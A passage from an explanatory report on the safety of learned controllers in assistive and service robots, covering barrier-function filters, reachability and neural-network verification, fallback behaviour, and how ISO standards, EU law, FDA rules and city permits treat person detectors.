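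But 0.59 metres is a typical error, not a worst case. If the errors follow a bell curve, perception will overstate the clearance by more than 0.59 metres about 8% to 16% of the time, depending on how much of the error is in depth. A larger margin covers more of these cases but keeps the chair further from people it may need to approach. A margin also doesn't protect people the detector has missed.

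When people are moving, the filter may have no workable command. If someone walks towards the chair at 1.4 m/s, h shrinks at v + 1.4, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh − 1.4. With γ = 0.5 and h = 1 metre, the chair must reverse at 0.9 m/s or faster, and it could hit somebody behind it.

*Can I join you?* (2026) tests a safety filter for a humanoid robot that joins groups of people. The filter leaves predicted velocities out of its barrier conditions because they are unreliable, and it checks commands at fixed intervals although its mathematics is based on continuous control. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention and doesn't claim that it guarantees collision-free movement.

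Such filters can still be useful. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a filter running 20 times a second steered a real robot around obstacles in a hallway and stopped it before the last one, even though the controller kept commanding it to accelerate forwards. In a forest, the filter prevented collisions while a person deliberately tried to drive the robot into trees. However, a neural network represents the filter's barrier function, so the safety layer is also partly learned.

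With shared control, the filter has to check the blended command, because two safe commands can blend into a dangerous one, as in the earlier pillar example. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applied barrier functions to the blended command of a remotely operated robot. This increased the smallest clearance and reduced the time spent breaking the safety limits. Participants in a virtual-reality study also reported less interference, so a filter that makes small corrections does not have to feel intrusive.

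### Every place the machine could reach

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states a machine could reach within a given time, allowing for measurement errors and any other uncertainty in the model. If none of these states is hazardous, the machine is safe for that period. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the software calculates a simpler, larger set that contains it. The extra states can cause unnecessary stops but don't weaken the guarantee.

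Calculating a braking zone is a small reachability problem. *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2011) describes a program from DFKI and its partners that calculates these zones for automated factory vehicles. The program takes in a range of possible speeds and turning rates instead of a single measurement. If the speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, the zone covers braking from every speed in that range. The team used Isabelle, a proof checker, to verify that the core of the code calculates a large enough zone. They doubted that an earlier Bremen method with precomputed zones was strictly correct, because it divided the floor into a grid.

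The proof depends on physical assumptions that can fail on a wheelchair:

- The vehicle stays on the same curve while braking. The Xeno doesn't, because its castors straighten. Widening the speed ranges can cover some deviation, but somebody has to check how much.
- Braking doesn't depend on the location. On a 1-in-12 ramp, gravity pulls the chair downhill at about 0.81 m/s². If the brakes provide the same force that gives 1 m/s² on level ground, only 0.19 m/s² is left. The braking distance from 6 km/h then rises from 1.4 to 7.5 metres.
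- Obstacles are stationary. Täubig and colleagues excluded moving ones partly because detecting and tracking people in a way that an outside body could certify seemed very difficult.

Reachability analysis can include people, but the sets soon become too large. Somebody who can walk at 1.4 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within a 3-metre radius by the time the chair in the earlier example has stopped. Few corridors are wide enough to steer around such a circle, which brings back the freezing robot problem. A designer can shrink the circle by assuming that people don't turn suddenly, but then the guarantee fails when somebody does. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023), a review written partly for regulators, describes safe interaction with moving people as a remaining fundamental challenge.

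### What can be proved about a neural network?

A reachability analysis that covers the learned controller must also account for the commands the network could give. Neural-network verification programs try to prove that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a defined set.

Many of these programs calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges can become much wider than necessary. For example, if two neurons carry the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. A program that treats the two inputs as unrelated gets a range of −0.2 to 0.2, and such errors add up over many layers.

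Verification is most useful for a network with only a few inputs. For example, a network might choose a wheelchair's speed from its current speed and the distance to an obstacle. The requirement could be that whenever the distance is under 1 metre, the chosen speed is under 0.5 m/s. If the program proves this, the requirement holds for every combination of inputs in that range, including untested ones. But the proof relies on the measured distance, which may be wrong.

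A network that takes in camera images is much harder to verify, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a person. Researchers therefore usually prove *robustness* around sample images instead. Let x₀ be a sample image and N(x) the network's output for image x. The network is robust around x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars denote the largest difference in any pixel or output value. In other words, if no pixel changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ.

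In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to prove this for a small camera-guided robot on a track of Lego road plates. They collected 385 images and trained a network to find the centre of the track. To make verification easier, they shrank the images to 112 × 112 pixels and removed the colour. They trained one version normally and another with an added penalty for breaking the robustness condition. The penalty made the network satisfy the condition much more often, but this doesn't prove that the network always satisfies it.

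The proof attempts failed. One leading verifier wasn't suited to networks that output positions instead of categories. Of four others, two couldn't process the network's design, one returned an error and one returned "unknown". A sixth tool calculated output ranges for a sample image. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the calculated range for the track's centre ran from pixel 9 to pixel 107 across the image. With a change of 0.01, the range covered the whole image. The version trained with the penalty did no better.

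If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, too small for an ordinary image file to record. Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But the ranges may equally come from the tool's approximations, so the result shows only that this tool couldn't rule out a failure by the network.

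Even a successful robustness proof wouldn't show that a wheelchair will detect a person. If the network misses someone in the sample image, robustness means that it also misses them in every nearly identical image. A network that always outputs "no person" is perfectly robust. The proof also stops applying when a person takes one step or the light changes from morning to evening, because many pixels change by far more than ε. As Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge, robustness around sample images gives no real guarantee for new ones.

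### When both systems miss the same thing

A safety layer can't help with a danger that neither it nor the main system detects, just as a second sensor didn't help when a half-open door hid the child from both. Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once an hour. If half of these commands involve a glass door that neither system can detect, the layer will miss one about every two hours, even if it catches all the others.

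In many prototypes, the controller and the safety layer share sensors or a computer. The nuclear inspection robot uses the same lidar and computer for navigation and its safety program, although Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should separate them. The DFKI chair runs its planner and driving assistant on one onboard computer. If that computer freezes, the assistant can't send a stop command, so something outside the computer has to stop the motors.

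A layer can also have blind spots that the main system doesn't. The Xeno's laser, 12 cm above the floor, measures the distance to a person's ankle, not to the toes in front of it. Like any horizontal scan, it also misses a staircase going down.

The layer's simplicity can be an advantage. The DFKI assistant doesn't need to recognise people to stop for them, but it would lose this protection if a designer made it use a neural network's list of detected people to save computing time.

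### Where stopping is the danger

Most of these layers rely on a stationary machine being safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that it isn't always safe, for instance when their robot stops near a hazard.

Suppose a wheelchair 1.1 metres long is crossing a road 6 metres wide. Its front has reached the middle, and a car is 50 metres away at 50 km/h. At 1.5 m/s, the chair clears the road in 2.7 seconds, and the car arrives after 3.6 seconds. If the layer stops the chair because of a false alarm, the rider's safety depends on the driver. A better fallback for a chair past the middle would be to keep going unless something is actually blocking its path. But the layer would then have to detect that the chair is on a road, which makes it more complex.

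On a slope, the chair needs a brake that holds it after it has stopped. Switching off the motors is enough only if doing so also engages the brake.

For a rider with poor trunk control, the layer should brake more gently and therefore earlier. If the rider can tolerate a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 6 km/h rises from 2.2 to 3.6 metres. A layer that uses the shorter zone will either hit the obstacle or brake too hard for the rider. Setting the speed limit and the zone for each rider avoids this. CoCoNav's final fallback is also to brake, so it needs the same adjustment before it carries a person.

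Walkers need a wider choice of responses because a sudden stop can unbalance the person leaning on the frame. The intelligent walker in the University of Tübingen's *MobilAssist* project predicts how the frame will tilt and whether the ground will support its wheels. It can then warn the user, stop, or choose a safe path close to the one the user intended. A warning takes longer to work than a brake, so the walker has to detect danger sooner if it is going to warn the user.

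### A layer that the rider can switch off

The DFKI chair's keypad lets the rider drive manually with or without the driving assistant. Driving without it is useful when a faulty sensor would otherwise leave the rider stranded, or when the rider needs to touch something with the chair, but the assistant doesn't protect the rider while it is off.

Riders are most likely to switch off the assistance in narrow spaces, where it intervenes most and where collisions are common. Suppose the assistance prevents 90% of collisions while it is on, but 70% of collisions would happen in narrow spaces where riders have switched it off. It then prevents only 27% overall. A trial in which the assistance always stays on would not show this effect, so developers should record when and where riders turn it off.

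Better planning means the safety layer has to intervene less. On the DFKI chair, the assistant seldom had to correct the automatic planner, but the commanded speed changed frequently in the manual drive that Mandel and colleagues show for comparison. The planner already keeps the chair away from walls, whereas a person often steers close to them on purpose. A safety layer that has been well tested with an automatic planner may therefore annoy a human driver.

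### Measured behaviour and planned responses on the AVD chair

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a low-cost wheelchair design in which a remote helper drives over the internet. An emergency stop has the highest priority, followed by an automatic layer that can only stop the chair, the rider's joystick and finally the remote driver. A separate small controller operates the motors and should stop them if the main computer fails. The paper is unusually clear about which parts the team has tested:

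| Part | Measured or observed | Specified but not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Returned fewer readings in mist and dust, but never lost the whole forward view | Stop remote driving if the lidar fails |
| Motion sensor | Lost contact on rough ground, with a gap of 2.06 seconds | Raise an alert after 0.5 seconds |
| Remote link | Commands took roughly 0.2 to 0.35 seconds to arrive | Go into neutral after 0.5 seconds without a valid message and brake after 1.5 |
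| Emergency stop | The prototype has a button connected to the small controller | Cut the motor power directly, without relying on that controller |

The lidar tests covered 2,025 scans. On average, the sensor returned 96% of its usual forward readings in mist, 93% in dust and 77% with a film over it. These figures measure whether the laser returned a distance, not whether the chair would have detected an obstacle. A trial rule, triggered by at least three readings within 1.1 metres, was triggered in all 1,878 scans with a test object. It was also triggered in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were nearby.

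The proposed stopping rule uses 50 cm instead. With the half-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, a chair can stop within that distance from up to about 2.2 km/h, if the distance is measured from the front of the chair. The design is for speeds below 2 km/h, so the rule is plausible but has little margin. At 6 km/h, 50 cm would be far too short.

The motion sensor's failure shows why the distinction in the table matters. Its wiring came loose during a rough drive, and the sensor delivered only 41 of 100 expected readings. The lidar and cameras kept recording, but the planned monitor didn't exist yet, and nothing raised an alert. Chandra and colleagues repaired the wiring, which makes that fault less likely but doesn't show whether the monitor would raise an alert if it happened again.

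The planned response to a lost connection also needs testing on a slope, because it might look safe on level ground. The design puts the drive into neutral one second before it applies the brake. If the wheels can turn freely in neutral, a chair on a 1-in-12 ramp will gain about 0.8 m/s during that second.

If the small controller freezes with its output set to run the motors, the current design has no reliable way to stop them, and the emergency stop depends on the same controller. The lidar also can't detect drop-offs or overhanging objects.

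The team has tested only a scaled-down vehicle with hobby motors. They haven't connected the system to a commercial wheelchair or run a formal trial with disabled people. Their next steps include deliberately causing the faults in the table and checking whether the chair responds as planned.

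## What do standards and laws require of a learned controller?

The AVD team set its own limits, such as half a second without a valid message. A company that sells a wheelchair or a service robot must also deal with standards and laws. *Standards* are voluntary technical requirements agreed on by committees of manufacturers, researchers and officials. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, an undated set of slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, explains that governments nevertheless build on them. In the EU, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding law, and anyone who disputes this has the burden of proof.

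That presumption applies only within the standard's scope, as stated in CEN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the European edition of the main robot standard. A manufacturer therefore first has to find out which standard covers its machine.

### Passengers and patients

The main standard for robots that help people in daily life is ISO 13482 (ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, 2014). It covers, in particular, robots that fetch and serve, robots that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people, but it excludes medical devices. In June 2026, the 2014 edition was still current but marked for revision, and the final draft of the second edition (ISO's *Robotics*) was in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" (Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*), so the new edition may have replaced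 the old one since.

Whether a robot is medical depends on its purpose. According to guidance from ISO (2019), an exoskeleton that compensates for a disability is a medical robot, but the same exoskeleton is a physical assistant robot if a nurse wears it to lift a patient. By this logic, a self-driving wheelchair for somebody who can't walk is not covered by ISO 13482, but a similar chair for tired airport passengers may be.

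The revision would change how the standard covers the airport passengers. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft put to a vote that year, drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. The final text may differ.

| Machine | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Powered wheelchair for a disabled person | Excluded as a medical device | Excluded as a medical device |
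| Self-driving chair sold for non-medical use | Covered | No requirements for carrying people |
| Exoskeleton that compensates for a disability | Excluded as a medical device | Excluded as a medical device |
| Exoskeleton that helps a nurse to lift | Covered | Covered in more detail |
| Robot that fetches things at home | Covered | Covered |

The draft also sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. It excludes driverless industrial trucks, which have their own standard and may include some hospital carts, and autonomous cargo transporters, which may include pavement delivery robots.

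ISO 7176-14 is the relevant standard for the power and control systems of powered wheelchairs. According to the listing for ISO (2022), it applies to chairs and scooters with a top speed of up to 15 km/h, in normal use and under some conditions of abuse and failure. The standard also limits the force a rider may need to operate some controls. The published scope doesn't mention detecting obstacles or people. In May 2026, the British edition, BSI's *Wheelchairs* (2022), was current but under review.

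A chair whose detector misses children could therefore still meet the wheelchair standard, because its joystick and motors respond properly to faults. The standard mostly protects the rider, and bystanders benefit mainly because a chair with sound controls is less likely to run away. Wheelchair makers can still use ISO 13482, which states that its principles may be useful for the robots it excludes. Grigioni and colleagues argue that self-driving wheelchairs with AI components have to take account of both ISO 7176-14 and the EU's AI Act.

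### What ISO 13482 asks of a robot's decisions

The 2014 edition has separate clauses on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, on navigation errors and on safety-related sensing of the surroundings. The 2024 draft keeps these subjects and adds headings on sensing objects and the travel surface, which could include kerbs and stairs.

For most hazards, the draft follows the usual order in machine safety. Designers should first remove the hazard or make it less harmful, then add protective functions, and only then warn the user about any remaining risk. For a wheelchair with a learned planner, that would mean limiting its speed and padding its front before relying on a safety layer. If a lower speed would remove a risk, a warning in the manual would not be an acceptable substitute.

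According to the 2019 guidance, a robot near people can respond safely without stopping. It can adjust its speed to an obstacle's distance and relative speed, much as the safety layers on the Bremen wheelchairs did. If a manufacturer relies on obstacle avoidance or speed control for safety, ISO 13482 specifies how reliably the control system must perform that function.

### Performance levels

A *performance level* describes how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, such as stopping when a scanner detects somebody. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine control systems, defines five levels by the average rate of dangerous failures:

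| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Level d therefore means a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper limit, a machine running day and night would average one dangerous failure in about 114 years.

Analysts choose the required level by asking how severe an injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the injury. If a severe injury is possible and exposure is frequent, the standard's decision chart gives level d when people may be able to get out of the way and level e when they hardly can. Level e allows a tenth of the failure rate that level d does. Level d might be enough around an alert adult in a wide lobby, but a patient on crutches in a narrow corridor would justify level e.

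Engineers then show that the hardware reaches that level. Suppose a scanner and its electronics have a dangerous failure once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times in a million hours. With one channel and no self-test, they reach level b. If a self-test catches 90% of these failures before anyone is harmed, the rate of dangerous failures falls to about 0.4 per million hours, not counting failures of the self-test itself. For higher levels, designers commonly use two channels, so that one failure doesn't disable the function.

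Jacobs lists the levels in a draft of the first edition of ISO 13482. A self-driving person carrier needed level d for its emergency stop and level e for avoiding hazardous collisions. According to a footnote, sensing might not be able to reach level e, in which case the manufacturer had to reduce the sensors' "systematic limits" as far as reasonably practicable. The committee may have changed these values before publication.

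The footnote is directly relevant to learned components because a detector that regularly misses children has a systematic limit. The phrase "as far as reasonably practicable" sets no limit on how many children the detector may miss, so the manufacturer and its assessor have to decide.

### Why a detector has no performance level

The failure rate in a performance level covers random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor or a burnt-out transistor. Mistakes in ordinary software don't happen at random, so ISO 13849-1 addresses them by setting requirements for how developers specify, write and test the program. These requirements help with the code that runs a neural network, but they don't establish how often the trained network will miss a person.

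A computer can therefore reach level d and reliably run a network that fails to detect a child. A second computer running a copy of the network doesn't help, because both copies would fail to detect the same child.

The detector's usual error rate is also in the wrong units, because it counts misses per image and not dangerous failures per hour. An approximate conversion is

dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × probability of missing the person for too long.

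Suppose somebody steps into a wheelchair's path once an hour and the detector misses 2% of these people for long enough to cause a collision. That makes 0.02 dangerous misses an hour, 20,000 times the upper limit for level d. On a crowded ward with ten such encounters an hour, the same detector would have ten times as many dangerous misses, although its hardware would be no more likely to break.

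Even after the conversion, the two numbers describe different things, because a broken sensor may endanger everyone until somebody repairs it, while a missed detection may last half a second.

Testing alone could hardly show that a detector meets such a limit. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a detector makes fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours takes about three million hours without a dangerous miss. Two hundred chairs driving eight hours a day would need just over five years to reach that total, and the detector would have to stay unchanged throughout.

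*Functional safety and AI systems* distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that other parts of the system keep from affecting safety. It also separates technology that existing safety standards can cover from technology that needs additional measures. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, published it in 2024 as technical report TR 5469. The report is guidance and doesn't set a minimum performance level for a person detector. The two organisations have been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

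### Certified bumpers and uncertified cameras

Developers often handle this problem by leaving the camera out of the certified safety functions. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes safety tests of service robots in German public places. A park-cleaning robot detected most of the test objects but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot had a safety-rated bumper but no safety-rated camera, so the assessors treated its collision avoidance as a useful but uncertified function.

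A bumper reacts only after it has touched somebody. If a robot moving at 0.3 m/s brakes at 1 m/s² as soon as the bumper is triggered, it travels another 4.5 cm before stopping. At 6 km/h, with the same braking, it travels another 1.4 metres. The certified bumper can therefore keep a very slow robot from pushing hard, but it can't stop a wheelchair at full speed from knocking somebody over.

The tests also showed that a limit has to apply in every mode. One robot had a target speed of 0.3 m/s when it drove itself, but it went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable impact force.

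Alternatively, a manufacturer can let a learned planner choose the route and use a safety-rated laser scanner to stop the machine. Jacobs explains that these scanners measure distances in one plane and can trigger a warning or a safe stop when something enters a set zone. The certified scanner still has the usual blind spots of a horizontal scan, including the space above and below its plane.

### When European law treats a wheelchair as a medical device

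Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, whether a product is a medical device also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. The definition includes products that compensate for a disability, so a powered wheelchair for a disabled person normally qualifies. Where machinery law has more specific safety requirements, the wheelchair must meet those too. A delivery robot or a hospital cart is normally classed as machinery and not as a medical device.

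The medical regulation protects patients, users and, where relevant, other people, so in principle it covers bystanders. But powered wheelchairs usually fall into class I, the lowest risk class. Manufacturers generally declare conformity themselves for this class, so an outside body may never examine how often the chair's detector misses someone.

Machinery law will become stricter on this point on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Under the regulation, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and machinery with such safety systems built in. The software must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for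 a year. These records can help investigators, but they won't show a person whom the sensors missed.

The word "self-evolving" is ambiguous. A detector that continues to learn in use clearly qualifies. Most detectors stop learning before sale, and a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. Bystanders would be better off if the term covered frozen networks, because these can also miss people.

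The rule applies only to components that perform a safety function. If a delivery robot has a learned planner and a separate safety layer made of hand-written geometric rules, its manufacturer can argue that only the layer is a safety component. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to use this design, provided the layer can stop the robot in time without relying on the planner.

### AI Act duties, and who escapes them

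As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component of a regulated product as high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The provider must then manage risks, use sufficiently representative data, state the system's accuracy and allow for human oversight. The data requirement matters for people who use canes or wheelchairs because many training sets include very few of them.

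On a plain reading, a class I wheelchair is not high-risk because its manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment. A small robot whose detector counts as a self-evolving safety component could then face stricter rules than a self-driving wheelchair that carries a paralysed person. A therapy exoskeleton may fall into a higher medical class, which would make its learned controller more likely to count as high-risk.

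These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

These European laws require manufacturers to assess and reduce risk, but none sets a maximum rate at which a system may fail to detect people. They leave numerical limits to standards, assessors and manufacturers.

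### Wheelchairs and exoskeletons in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places powered wheelchairs and powered leg exoskeletons in class II, the middle of its three classes for medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's special rules for exoskeletons also call for clinical testing, a training programme for users, and software testing with a hazard analysis.

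Equivalence to an older model is a reasonable test for a wheelchair's new battery or frame. It is harder to apply to a learned controller, because the older model may have left all the steering to the rider. The FDA can ask for additional evidence, but class II status doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate for a detector.

The US statute requires the FDA to judge a device's safety with respect to the people for whom it is intended, which for a wheelchair means the rider. The agency can still consider collisions with others, but the statute refers to bystanders less directly than the European regulation does. A self-driving chair that its maker doesn't intend for medical use may not need FDA clearance, and then the rider also has to rely on general product-safety law and voluntary standards.

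### When an update creates a different machine

Standards and laws have to specify when new software requires a new assessment. Under the 2019 ISO guidance, anyone who alters a robot's software beyond the manufacturer's stated limits must carry out a new risk assessment. The guidance gives the example of a non-medical robot put to medical use. Retraining a person detector doesn't change its purpose, so the rule covers retraining only if the manufacturer sets technical limits as well as limits on use.

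Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. If a hospital made such a change by retraining its delivery robots on its own, it could take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The AI Act similarly exempts some changes to a high-risk learning system if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

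In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates covered by it without another submission. FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how these plans work for AI.

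For a wheelchair's person detector, the plan might allow retraining on new pictures taken at wheelchair height. How much the plan protects people depends on its acceptance test. If the test requires only better average accuracy, a new version could pass while detecting more adults but fewer children. A safer plan would require that detection not get worse for any important group.

Such a test needs a lot of data. If the old version misses 5% of wheelchair users and the new one misses 7%, the manufacturer would need pictures of about 2,200 wheelchair users for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice the number of people with any kind of mobility aid in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues built. Testing both versions on the same pictures would lower the number needed.

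### Permits for pavement robots

Delivery robots have no rider, so their rules should mainly protect bystanders. US state laws vary widely. A 2020 Pennsylvania law allows "personal delivery devices" weighing up to 550 pounds unloaded to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. At those limits (250 kg and 5.4 m/s), a robot has more than five times the kinetic energy of the heaviest and fastest robot in the Swiss crash tests. Operators may choose to run their robots much slower, as Coco says it does.

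Cities can add conditions through permits and contracts. *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (Tu, 2026) reports that West Hollywood, California, began its delivery-robot programme in 2020 without penalties. Its new contract includes annual fees, as well as penalties for robots that break disability-access rules or leave their permitted area. The companies Serve and Coco must also pay the city $4 per robot per day from advertising. This money goes into a fund for accessibility improvements, and the city expects the fund to receive $40,000 to $80,000 a year.

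Chicago allows the robots under a pilot programme, and the two broken bus shelters show why the wording of penalties matters. A robot that hits a shelter may be inside its permitted area and not blocking anyone's way, so penalties like West Hollywood's wouldn't clearly apply. A permit could instead require operators to report every contact and who or what was driving.

Cities already ask for other data. Washington, D.C., requires its only operator, Robot.com, to report pavement obstructions, and the company recorded about 35,000 data points in a year there and in nearby Arlington. More cities now require operators to report where their robots go. Such data can help a city find missing kerb ramps, but they don't measure how often a robot fails to detect a person.

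The companies present their robots as a help to disabled people. Coco tells BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, about obstacles its robots meet in Chicago and three other US cities. It also persuaded Los Angeles to add three kerb ramps that both wheelchair users and its robots needed. Critics say the robots block the pavement, especially for wheelchair users. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge says complaints are infrequent. Complaints are a weak measure of the problem, though, because a wheelchair user who has had to turn back may not know whom to tell.

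David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, says robots shouldn't use a pavement that is too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user, but he declined to give a minimum width. For a robot 60 cm wide and a wheelchair 65 cm wide, with 10 cm of clearance between them and at each edge of the pavement, the minimum is 1.55 metres. That assumes the robot keeps to one side. If it breaks down in the middle, the pavement has to be 2.3 metres wide for the wheelchair to get past with the same clearance.
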